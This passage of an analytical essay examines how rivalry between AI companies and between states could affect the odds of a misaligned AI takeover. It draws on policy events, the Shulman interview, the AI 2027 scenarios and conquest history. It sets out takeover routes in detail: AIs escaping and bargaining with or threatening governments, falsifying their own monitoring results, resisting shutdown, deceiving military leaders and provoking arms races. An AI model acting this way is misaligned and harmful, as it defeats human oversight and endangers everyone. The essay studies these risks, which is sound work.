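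Anthropic probably wasn't trying to avoid scrutiny, since it allowed this review. But some examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers with only that evidence would have been too confident in it. A company may have commercial or security reasons to withhold such examples, since they could show competitors or attackers how it monitors its models.

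Eleven days before METR's review came out, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

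Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The role of competition is also unclear, because OpenAI referred to sensitive information in general, and the "interests" the researchers complained about could include the company's reputation as well as its market share. If competition did play a part, the pressure was probably commercial, since companies guard information that competitors could use.

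About five weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises, under agreed rules about publication. This is consistent with both OpenAI's and the researchers' accounts of the dismissals, because a company may want outside experts to examine its work and still want to control what they learn and how.

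### Government access and disclosure laws

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that these actions amounted to licensing in practice.

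The government kept two leading models off the market for almost three weeks, longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States cannot risk a delay. Bessent could reply that withdrawing a finished model does not stop its developer from training the next one. Still, export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so in this case rivalry between states gave the government a legal tool for slowing a company.

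The framework gives officials much more insight into new models than it gives the public. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

State laws allow more public scrutiny. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they manage risk, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI published a new governance framework in response, which OpenAI said also addressed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety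 incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

These laws address commercial pressure, because a company that reveals an embarrassing incident loses less if its competitors have to reveal theirs. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the rule covers. Requiring a company to publish a safety policy also doesn't determine how strict the policy is, and OpenAI's exception for careless competitors was in a public document. Neither state can impose its rules on a developer that does business only in China.

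### Whether the United States and China are racing

Bessent's argument assumes that China is trying to reach the same goal first. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts this. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people probably believe the story, but others may be exaggerating the threat. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and they compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain persuaded governments that a foreign danger was greater than it was.

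If this is right, part of the apparent pressure between states is commercial. A company that wants lighter regulation can say that China will win otherwise. By September 2026 some executives were asking governments for restraint instead, which does not fit this explanation well. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was skeptical, citing a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

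There is also evidence that China is interested in very powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, list Alibaba, a large Chinese technology company, among the firms aiming for superintelligence, and cite its chief executive's statement that AGI is now the company's main objective. But Alibaba's plans don't prove what the Chinese government intends, just as the plans of Meta, which is on the same list, don't prove what the US government intends.

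Rendall and colleagues add that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". Outsiders might not be able to detect a secret programme. They also find less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, which suggests that neither government yet treats AI as it once treated nuclear weapons.

American policy has been inconsistent as well. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The government later loosened its export controls so that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would not have allowed those sales to its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a state is racing only if reaching AGI first is the main driver of its AI policy. American officials' statements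 fit that description more consistently than their actions do.

The doubts about whether governments are racing concern what they are doing now. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. Leaders who came to expect this would have a strong reason to start racing.

### Chip controls

The United States tightened its chip controls again in November 2026. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

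Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected that losing this access entirely would double the gap between its major releases, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This is one company's reported worst-case estimate, and licences or other suppliers might soften the effect.

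The competition here is plainly between states, and the new rule could help or harm safety. If it slows China, American developers would have a longer lead, which they could use to work on safety or to move further ahead. But controls on technology are one of the signs of an arms race that Rendall and colleagues had found largely missing, so the rule makes it more accurate to describe the competition as a race. It may also make safety measures harder to sustain in China. If close monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed for risky work, as at OpenAI, a developer that is short of chips has more reason to skip the monitoring.

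### The missing comparison

We can't tell how much competition changed these decisions, because nobody has seen the same developers build the same systems without rivals. Without competitors, OpenAI's September pause might have lasted six months instead of eleven days. OpenAI might also have risked losing fewer customers after the Hugging Face incident, and therefore not paused at all.

The available comparisons don't settle how much competition changed developers' behavior. OpenAI reportedly shortened its safety reviews after GPT-4, as competition grew, but over the same period it also gained experience and began releasing models more often. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic did not. The two companies were competing with each other, so competition alone cannot easily explain the difference. The Hugging Face incident may explain more of it.

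Statements from people inside the companies are useful but not neutral. An executive who blames competitors for the company's speed may be describing real pressure or making an excuse. The public record is also incomplete, and it probably makes developers look more careful than they are, because a company has much more reason to announce a pause than a skipped test.

A reliable measure of haste would still not give a value for U, because nobody knows how many of the tests a hurried developer skips would have revealed a system disposed to attempt takeover. Nor does anyone know whether the extra weeks OpenAI took made such a system less likely.

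## The view that conflict gives a misaligned AI openings

An AI that could defeat all of humanity at once would gain nothing from human conflict. A weaker AI might need human help to take over, and it could expect the most help from people who feared other humans more than they feared the AI. In that case, human conflict would raise D, the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman said that the way misaligned AIs could take over would depend largely on when they tried. If they stayed hidden while people built robots and automated armies, they would eventually need no allies, because they could simply stop obeying orders. But while they waited, people might discover their plans or replace them with newer AIs that had different goals. Rendall and colleagues describe how people who fear that an AI will gain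 the upper hand may try to shut it down, which gives an AI that expects this a reason to strike first, even if both sides would prefer to cooperate. An AI that acted early might well be too weak to win alone.

### Offers to countries that are behind

Shulman imagines AIs that have already broken their software controls and negotiate at least as well as effective human politicians. They could copy themselves onto computers abroad and offer their services to governments. If the United States and its allies had the best AI, the offer might go to an outcast such as North Korea, or to a great power such as Russia or China. The government would supply workers and infrastructure for robot factories and data centres that the AIs controlled, in return for technology to catch up with its rivals.

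In a 2016 passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Lukas Gloor similarly suggests that an AI could offer other countries its code and directions for using it. The best targets would be governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain".

A government would have little reason to trust an AI that had escaped from its developer. Shulman thinks the AI could partly overcome this by handing over things whose value the government could check immediately. A better radar, for example, would work even if the AI planned to betray the government later. Shulman also thinks the technology the AI embodied might be worth as much as the planet, so it would have a lot to sell.

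Patel doubted that any government, even China's or Russia's, would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, including that it never chose the officials who command it and that treating its partners well afterwards would take few of its resources. Some of its promises might be true. Patel suggested that the AI could also pose as a criminal gang that wanted to rent servers, so that officials would not know they were dealing with an AI. He gave Lyndon Johnson as an example of a successful human deceiver. Johnson convinced conservative Southern politicians for decades that he was their ally and accepted their help, then did the opposite of what they wanted once he was president.

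An AI could use threats as well as bribes. Shulman thinks an AI with a weapon able to kill most people would have the bargaining position of a nuclear superpower, and that governments would hesitate to bomb its data centres. It could also threaten individual leaders, or spare only the countries that surrendered. Such threats could also work against a united humanity, but they work better if each government hopes the AI will spare it and ruin its neighbours.

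Shulman thinks persuasion would be one of several tools an AI could use, and that it might only occasionally decide the outcome. In his view, people resist persuasion, and propaganda is not "a magic weapon".

### The fear that somebody else will accept

A government may fear that if it rejects the AI's offer, a neighbour will accept it or the leading powers will pull further ahead. Shulman expects the AI to exploit this fear.

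Suppose a government values its present position at 100 and an AI takeover at 0. If any country hosts the AI, the risk of takeover is 10 percent, and a second host adds nothing to that risk. If only the rival hosts the AI and there is no takeover, the government falls behind and values the result at 80. Let r be the chance that the rival accepts. Then:

value of hosting = 0.9 × 100 = 90

value of refusing = (1 − r) × 100 + r × 0.9 × 80 = 100 − 28r

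Hosting is better if r exceeds about 36 percent. The government would certainly refuse if it trusted its rival to refuse, but moderate suspicion is enough to make it accept. If it did not mind falling behind, refusing would be worth 100 − 10r, which is at least 90, so suspicion alone would give it no reason to accept. Enmity has the same effect here as in the racing model, where it leads teams to accept risks they would all prefer to avoid.

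The result depends on a second host adding no risk. If two hosts would give the AI enough factories and weapons to raise the risk to 25 percent, the government would accept only if r were above 77 percent. Governments that understood how each new host strengthened the AI would therefore be less likely to accept.

On the other hand, the AI does not need many governments to say yes. If it approached 30 governments, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of accepting, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one would accept.

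One or two allies might be enough, because the AI could make them much stronger. Shulman recalls that in the invasions of Iraq, American forces destroyed about a hundred times as much as they lost, largely because their weapons were better aimed. An AI could improve its allies' aim and military intelligence before building them anything new. Once the allies were too dangerous to attack, it could safely expand its factories on their territory. Shulman finds it plausible that much of the work of subjugating humanity would be "done by human factions trying to navigate things for themselves".

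A government allied with the AI might plan to accept its help and remove it from power later. Patel noted that the Taliban and the Vietcong had defeated a far better equipped United States. Shulman replied that American forces had held back for ethical, legal and reputational reasons, and that an AI could use the cameras and microphones in billions of phones to find rebels before they organised. If Shulman is right, a government that regretted the alliance would have to act while the AI still depended on it.

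No government has received such an offer, so there is no direct evidence of how many would accept. By this argument, though, distrust between a leading country and those behind it could be enough to give a misaligned AI an opening, even if no two countries were at war.

### Crises that no AI arranges

An AI might also benefit from a conflict without making a deal with anyone. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects an unrecoverable catastrophe during "some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, AI systems that seek influence have by then spread through the economy and government. They behave well as long as people could recover from a failure and remove them. Then a shock causes a few automated systems to fail, their failures disrupt others, and frightened people make things worse. In the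 aftermath, the influence-seeking systems gain more by competing for power than by cooperating with existing institutions.

Conflict may affect when this catastrophe happens more than whether it happens. Christiano expects it during a crisis because that is when recovery would first be impossible. If people kept increasing their reliance on the same systems, a smaller shock could have the same effect later. Peace would then only postpone the catastrophe, although people might use the extra years to find and fix the problem.

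Kempkey and colleagues warn that war could also make a misbehaving AI harder to notice and stop. If a power station fails in wartime, for example, the cause might be a bomb, an enemy hacker, a missing part or an AI. Officials would probably suspect the enemy first, and engineers might be unable to reach the site. Kempkey and colleagues add that interactions among many different AI systems and people can make failures harder to predict. They consider this the most speculative of their three routes to losing control.

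A misaligned AI could deliberately add to the confusion. Rendall and colleagues warn that deception and propaganda, including by third parties, could make states more likely to miscalculate in a crisis, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. An AI that wanted two countries to fight could fake evidence against each of them, though it would have to fool intelligence agencies with long experience of human deception.

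### The story of a fugitive AI

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario imagines how an AI might exploit divisions between states. Agent-4, a misaligned AI owned by the leading American company, expects its developers to discover its goals and shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. China's best AI, which is also misaligned, secretly cooperates with it. When the US President orders Agent-4's shutdown, China also freezes the copies it holds, but Agent-4 has already hidden others on computers around the world.

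In November 2027, Agent-4 arranges for its software to leak onto the internet and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It concedes they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It says they can watch everything it does and switch it off whenever they like. It also warns that if they turn it down, the countries that accept will soon leave them behind.

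The United States threatens any country that hosts Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also offers to share 15 percent of its AI computing power with countries that let inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4, and gives its closest allies votes on some of the most important decisions about AI. Many countries accept. But over a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections because they think the offer would leave them dependent on the United States. They begin to use Agent-4 for minor tasks.

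Agent-4 then makes itself harder to do without. It helps criminal groups so that governments will need its help against crime, and it spreads anti-American stories online. As fear of war grows, many countries put it in charge of aiming their drones and missiles, and it hacks into other countries' military software.

Even with all this, the two AIs estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting would not help, because the United States has far more computing power and will soon have a much stronger AI of its own. The two AIs decide to push the world towards war. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates with a swarm of drones, and Russia and China warn that they may use nuclear weapons if the United States keeps advancing its AI. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure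 and then stops. The AIs conclude that they probably cannot provoke a war large enough to cripple humanity's defences, so they negotiate.

American restraint prevents a war, and the AIs agree to leave Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of the rest of the universe. They would probably lose a war, but they can demand this much because even a failed attack would kill huge numbers of people. Much of their ability to threaten such an attack came from governments that distrusted the United States and so let the AIs in. Human conflict could therefore do harm even if it never led to a successful takeover, and D does not include that harm.

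The scenario is fiction, so its events are not evidence that real governments would behave this way. The 10 percent figure is what two fictional AIs believe. The author assumed that alignment was slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, that the US government was somewhat more competent, and that AIs were better at manipulating people. The author also notes that if the deal had broken down, the AIs would have attempted a takeover and a world war would have followed. The version where the deal holds was easier to work out.

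American restraint in the story also depends heavily on good advice. Leaders in Washington are tempted to ignore the threats until Elara-3, an AI that really is on their side, persuades them to make a deal. A government without a trustworthy AI might have escalated.

Kokotajlo, who helped to shape the scenario, felt that its upheavals and final treaty were "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". The United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. He still took the story seriously because similar things happen quite often in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, where people play out a crisis as a game. But players know that nobody will die if they gamble, so they may take risks that real leaders would avoid.

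### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes conquered much larger societies with local help. Kokotajlo has used three such cases to dispute the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico with 11 ships, 508 soldiers and 16 horses, according to HistoryNet, and conquered the Aztec Empire of many millions of people between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire in Peru about a decade later. In the same period, Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

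Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons fully explain these victories. The Spaniards had steel armour, horses and guns, but the Aztecs could still kill armoured men, and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country much better than Cortés did.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from earlier conquests. They could judge when to break a promise, which outrages people would put up with, and how to win allies. They succeeded even though they were fighting among themselves. Cortés had disobeyed his superiors and had to defeat an army they sent to arrest him.

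Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with technology and skill only somewhat better than its opponents'. This might happen through a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group would win, and its advisers would be in charge by the end of the war.

Cortés described taking advantage of divisions in a letter to the Emperor Charles V, part of which Fitch (2004) reproduces. The people of one province had warned him not to trust the vassals of the Aztec ruler Moctezuma. "I was not a little pleased on seeing their want of harmony," he wrote, because it would make both sides easier to conquer. He privately thanked each side for its advice and told each that it was the better friend to him. The letter is good evidence that he noticed the opportunity, but weaker evidence that his cunning decided the war, because he had defied his superiors and had a strong motive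 to impress the emperor.

### The part the allies played

Modern accounts give much more of the credit to Cortés's Native allies. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo writes that the conquest would have been impossible without them. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They fought the Spaniards in September 1519, then joined them and provided food, shelter, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. By the time the Aztec capital fell, a few thousand Spaniards were fighting alongside many times more Indigenous warriors, according to Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*.

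Both sides of the alliance shaped the record to suit themselves. Spanish reports deliberately understated the number of Native soldiers, according to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*. The Tlaxcaltecs responded with a pictorial history in which their warriors rescue an injured Cortés during the siege. Carballo explains that they presented themselves as steadfastly loyal to help them negotiate with Spain for some self-government, and that some of their pictures replace their first battles with the Spanish with a friendly welcome.

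The historian Matthew Restall goes further and treats the final siege as a war among factions of Indigenous nobles, which Cortés's captains did not control. If this is right, the conquest is a poor example of a small, clever force directing everyone else, and Kokotajlo's conclusion about moderately superior AIs loses some of its support. But the conquest becomes a better example of how existing conflicts can bring an outsider to power, since the Tlaxcaltecs already had reason to fight the Aztecs before Cortés arrived.

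Spain's local allies did misjudge how much independence they would keep. Carballo explains that a powerful city-state in the region would normally tax the people it defeated and let them run their own affairs, whereas Spain was starting to rule its American territories directly. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century, but Shulman notes that the Spaniards gradually subjugated all their allies. A government that made a deal with an AI could make a similar mistake if it assumed that the AI wanted what human conquerors usually want, such as taxes and obedience.

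Modern governments would have some advantages over the Tlaxcaltecs. They know about the conquest of Mexico, and researchers have warned them for years about misaligned AI. They may also be more willing to think of humanity as one side. The Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to see the Aztecs as natural allies against the Europeans. But a warning helps only if leaders believe it, and in the AI Futures scenario many leaders prefer to believe that the United States has slandered a harmless AI.

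### Disease, ships and ordinary division

Kokotajlo's critics have objected that disease explains the conquests in the Americas. Smallpox, measles and other illnesses from Europe and Asia killed enormous numbers of people who had no immunity. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, so Europeans could evidently win without it. Disease did help the Spaniards indirectly, by weakening their opponents and causing chaos, but Kokotajlo doubted that it could have reduced those opponents' strength by more than 90 percent. On that estimate, a force that could defeat a society 10,000 times its size with the help of disease could have defeated one 1,000 times its size without it.

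Matthew Barnett thought this calculation was much too simple. He argued that if nine in ten people die, the survivors may have no working chain of command, and such a society has lost far more than 90 percent of its power. Kokotajlo at first accepted that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but dropped this qualification after reading three history books on the subject.

If the Spaniards could win only because Mexico and Peru were in chaos, an AI might also do much better in a disordered world than in an orderly one. War is one source of disorder, although few wars have done as much damage as the epidemics in Mexico and Peru.

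Afonso's conquests are a good answer to the objection about disease, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of division. Portuguese ships may have mattered more than diplomacy, and better ships would also have helped against a united opponent. The monsoon winds around India reverse every six months, so merchants sailed predictable routes, and a strong fleet would have known where to find them.

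India is a clearer case of division. Patel points out that the British East India Company gained power there by allying with some kingdoms against others. Disease does not explain the company's victory over the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. Its commander, Robert Clive, had persuaded Mir Jafar, the head of the ruler's army, to change sides, and many of the soldiers went with him.

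A more basic difficulty is that human societies are normally divided. Mexico, Peru and India were divided when Europeans conquered them, but so were most places that nobody conquered. Japan in the 1850s faced Western powers with much better weapons. Its government fell in a civil war the following decade, but the country stayed independent and quickly modernised. Historians would need to compare divided societies with united ones to find out how much division helps a conqueror, and there are hardly any united ones to study.

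This also makes it harder to say how much a particular war would help an AI. Even in a very peaceful year, it could find rival governments, competing companies and people with grievances. As an invented example, suppose an AI had a 20 percent chance of beating a perfectly united humanity, a 50 percent chance in ordinary peacetime and a 55 percent chance during a major war. Division would add 35 percentage points to its chances, but the war would account for only 5 of them. Preventing the war would then do little to lower D. Governments might achieve more by agreeing in advance to report and refuse any offer from an escaped AI, which even unfriendly states could do.

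### War as a source of caution

War might even reduce a misaligned AI's chances of taking over. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that conflict could make governments more wary of new and unpredictable systems, because a wartime failure can be a military or political disaster. Commanders may prefer slower, more reliable equipment and insist that people approve important decisions. This caution could have an upstream effect, by keeping a dangerous AI out of sensitive roles, and a downstream one, by leaving fewer weapons and networks within reach of an AI that tried to seize control.

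Countries that fear attack also protect their systems better, as with the isolated nuclear weapons that Fearon describes. Isolating a missile base to keep out foreign hackers also makes it harder for an AI to get in. The AI Futures scenario similarly assumes that Agent-4 and its Chinese partner gain control of drones and missiles in many countries but cannot break into any country's nuclear command systems.

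Rivals also watch each other closely. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted monitoring, and intelligence from public sources such as satellite images, could make problems easier to observe even during a war, though someone would still have to interpret the evidence correctly. In the scenario, American intelligence notices that China's AI has improved enormously in less than two months but does not realise that Agent-4 is the reason, and the United States responds by speeding up its own AI work. Spying can also create openings. Agent-4 first got out of its developer's control by letting Chinese hackers steal it.

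A government at war may be able to act faster once it has identified the danger. It often has emergency powers to seize a data centre or cut off its electricity without waiting for a court, and its officials have often practised working without the internet. These powers would help little against an AI on enemy territory, where any strike could widen the war.

A very destructive war could hurt the AI too. In their interview, Patel and Shulman discussed how AIs would rely, at least at first, on global supply chains for computer chips and other equipment. Shulman thought an AI might be willing to start a mutually destructive war if it had a hidden facility from which it could rebuild industry, but that such a facility would have to be very large or require much more advanced technology than exists today. Until it had one, an AI would have reason to prefer a world too divided to act against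 it but peaceful enough to keep its data centres running, so a long period of hostility without open war might suit it best.

The Tlaxcaltecs' experience shows how the same conflict can both protect people and expose them. Decades of resisting the Aztecs had given them a strong army, which they used against the Spaniards when they first met. But it had also left them eager to defeat the Aztecs, and within two years their army was helping the Spaniards take the Aztec capital. Similarly, a country on the edge of war might be unusually hard for an AI to hack, but also more willing than usual to consider its offers. That willingness is likely to grow if the country is losing, because its leaders then risk less by accepting.

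## Cases that are both upstream and downstream

The distinction between upstream and downstream effects is clearest if an AI attempts a takeover soon after people build it. But a misaligned AI might work for people for months or years first, and human rivalry could influence what they let it do. We can classify such an effect by asking whether conflict changed the AI's goals and abilities, the resources it had access to, or the human response.

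### Automated armies

Shulman told Patel that governments might build the forces that an AI later used against them. In this scenario, AIs secretly take control of the servers they run on. The software that trains and monitors them runs on the same servers, so they can falsify the results, which continue to look good to their developers. Meanwhile, each major power fears that a rival with automated factories and weapons would leave it helpless, so each builds its own. Eventually, someone gives an order to a largely automated military, and it does not obey.

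Patel doubted that anyone would be naive enough to give one AI control of all the robots. Shulman replied that AIs would have designed the robots' software and made sure it was vulnerable.

Shulman thinks a country a year or two ahead could put off building an automated army, because it would still have time to build one later. Close rivals are more likely to take the risk. Suppose the army takes six months to build. A country with an 18-month lead could spend a year checking its AI and still finish its army by the time its rival could start. With a two-month lead, the same year of checks would leave it without an army for ten months after its rival had one.

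The extra year helps only if the checks work. If the AIs have already corrupted the tools that people use to check them, a cautious country might spend the year reading false reports and then build the army anyway.

In this scenario, rivalry gives the AIs factories and weapons and leaves people with fewer forces of their own, which raises D. It does not change the AIs' goals, but it may also raise U, because an AI that would not risk fighting a human army might rebel once it commanded the army itself.

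A peaceful world might build some of the same machines. Shulman points out that AI could control a robot industry even if no country formed a robot army, and countries would want that industry for the wealth it produced. In that case, rivalry would mainly make countries build faster, add weapons and check the machines less.

No country has an army like this, but the United States is automating its military quickly. The War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, plans to develop AI-powered swarms and "battle management agents". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes a January 2026 memo telling officials that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". That phrase may refer to ordinary errors rather than hostile goals. But an official who followed the memo could deploy a misaligned system and arm it in a single decision.

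Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in areas such as testing and evaluation as "operational risks". He set up a team that can waive requirements not imposed by law, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine and improve military drone operations, as described in Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Two months later the Pentagon was still working out the details, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

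Rivals can also agree on limits. In November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Two months earlier, he had ruled out a pause in AI development because China would not pause. Human involvement would offer little protection in Shulman's scenario, however, if the people approving each decision relied on false reports from the AI.

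Several countries have promised not to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

### The committee's vote in *AI 2027*

In the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the leading American company, OpenBrain, uses 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 to do its research. Its safety researchers find that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage that work. Other tests suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. The researchers want to stop using it until they know more. But the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival,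 DeepCent, is only two months behind.

A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Less worried researchers and executives argue that slowing down would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

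In this story, rivalry affected how humans responded to a warning, before any takeover attempt. A successful shutdown would have prevented the attempt, so the vote to continue has an upstream effect. It has a downstream effect too, because Agent-5 is far more capable than Agent-4 and eventually controls factories and weapons. The vote also lets Agent-4 choose the goals of the AI that takes over.

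Rivalry did not make this outcome inevitable. *AI 2027* has another ending in which DeepCent is just as close but the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its own fear of misalignment. Two changed votes would have reversed the result.

In the slower ending, OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, brings in outside experts and questions isolated copies, which contradict one another. This gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down before the company's two-month lead runs out. But the replacement speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To stay ahead, the President makes five other American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. A country without such reserves of computing power would find it harder to shut down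 a system like Agent-4.

Kokotajlo later admitted, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, that the shutdown was unrealistically easy and that Agent-4 would probably have found a way to resist. If so, a vote to stop could itself set off a takeover attempt, though by a weaker AI than Agent-5.

A story cannot show how real committees would vote. OpenAI did pause its training in September 2026 with competitors close behind, but only after an AI agent visibly bypassed its restrictions. The committee in the story has to act on ambiguous test results, which are much easier to explain away.

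### Rivalry that an AI stirs up

Agent-5 uses the race with China to gain power. It suggests that it could carry out untraceable cyberattacks and win the arms race if it had more autonomy. China's leader, frightened by evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the United States refuses because it is winning.

In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-5 convinces the American military in 2028 that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. Generals put aside their discomfort about taking people out of military decisions. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. Both countries set up AI-planned industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

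Giving an AI a larger role makes it more powerful and makes any misalignment harder to detect. Kempkey and colleagues warn that signs of misalignment may go unnoticed for longer if a system no longer needs human approval. They add that people could avoid much of this danger by keeping the power to audit and override the system's decisions.

The rivalry in this story is only partly a human cause of the takeover, because the AIs helped create it. Agent-5 can easily make the United States and China fear each other because they were already racing. Making peace beforehand might have made this harder, though it would achieve little against an AI that could make any two governments fear each other. If the United States had accepted a pause with inspections, inspectors might have been able to check Agent-5's claims about Chinese weapons.

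Governments can also exaggerate threats without an AI's help, as the United States did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that people may bring AI into decisions about war because those selling the technology exaggerate threats. A misaligned AI might only need to repeat the sellers' exaggerated claims.

An AI that gained power by encouraging an arms race could gain still more by ending it. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AIs of two rival countries propose a peace agreement in 2029 under which one new AI replaces them all. Governments believe the new AI will serve everyone, but it inherits the misaligned AIs' goals and has no rival.

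### When an attempt begins

Agent-5's lies also make it hard to say when its takeover attempt begins. If the lies are the first step of the attempt, the weapons build-up that follows affects D. If they are only preparation, the build-up can affect U as well.

Suppose a misaligned AI starts manipulating governments in 40 of 100 possible futures, openly tries to seize control in 20 of those, and succeeds in 18. The table below shows how U and D depend on which step counts as the start of the attempt.

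| Start of the attempt | U | D | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating governments | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Openly seizing control | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The risk of takeover is 18 percent in both rows, but an analyst who combined U from the first row with D from the second would wrongly get 36 percent.

A sensible place to draw the line is the point where the AI can no longer go back to normal work if its plan goes badly. By this standard, Agent-5 is still preparing when it lies to the generals, because it could abandon the plan and remain a trusted adviser.

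### Whether preparation needs its own category

A misaligned AI may then exist for a long time before it tries to take over. Calling this period "preparation" is useful because people have different options during it. It is too late to train that AI differently from the start, but they can still decide what to connect it to, whether to arm it and whether to keep using it. These decisions can be hard to reverse. Kempkey and colleagues note that a system is difficult to remove once a country has built its infrastructure around it.

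Preparation is a period of time rather than a third kind of effect. Events during this period can change the risk of takeover only by changing the chance of an attempt or the chance that the attempt succeeds. Two categories are therefore enough, provided that a single event can belong to both.

We could still give preparation its own term in the formula. Let B be the chance that somebody builds an AI that would attempt a takeover if it could, and P the chance that such an AI gets into a position to try and does so. Then U = B × P, and:

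risk = B × P × D

The extra term separates mistakes in training from mistakes in how people use the AI. It does not make the factors independent, because a government that gives a misaligned AI an army may raise both P and D.

### How one decision changes both U and D

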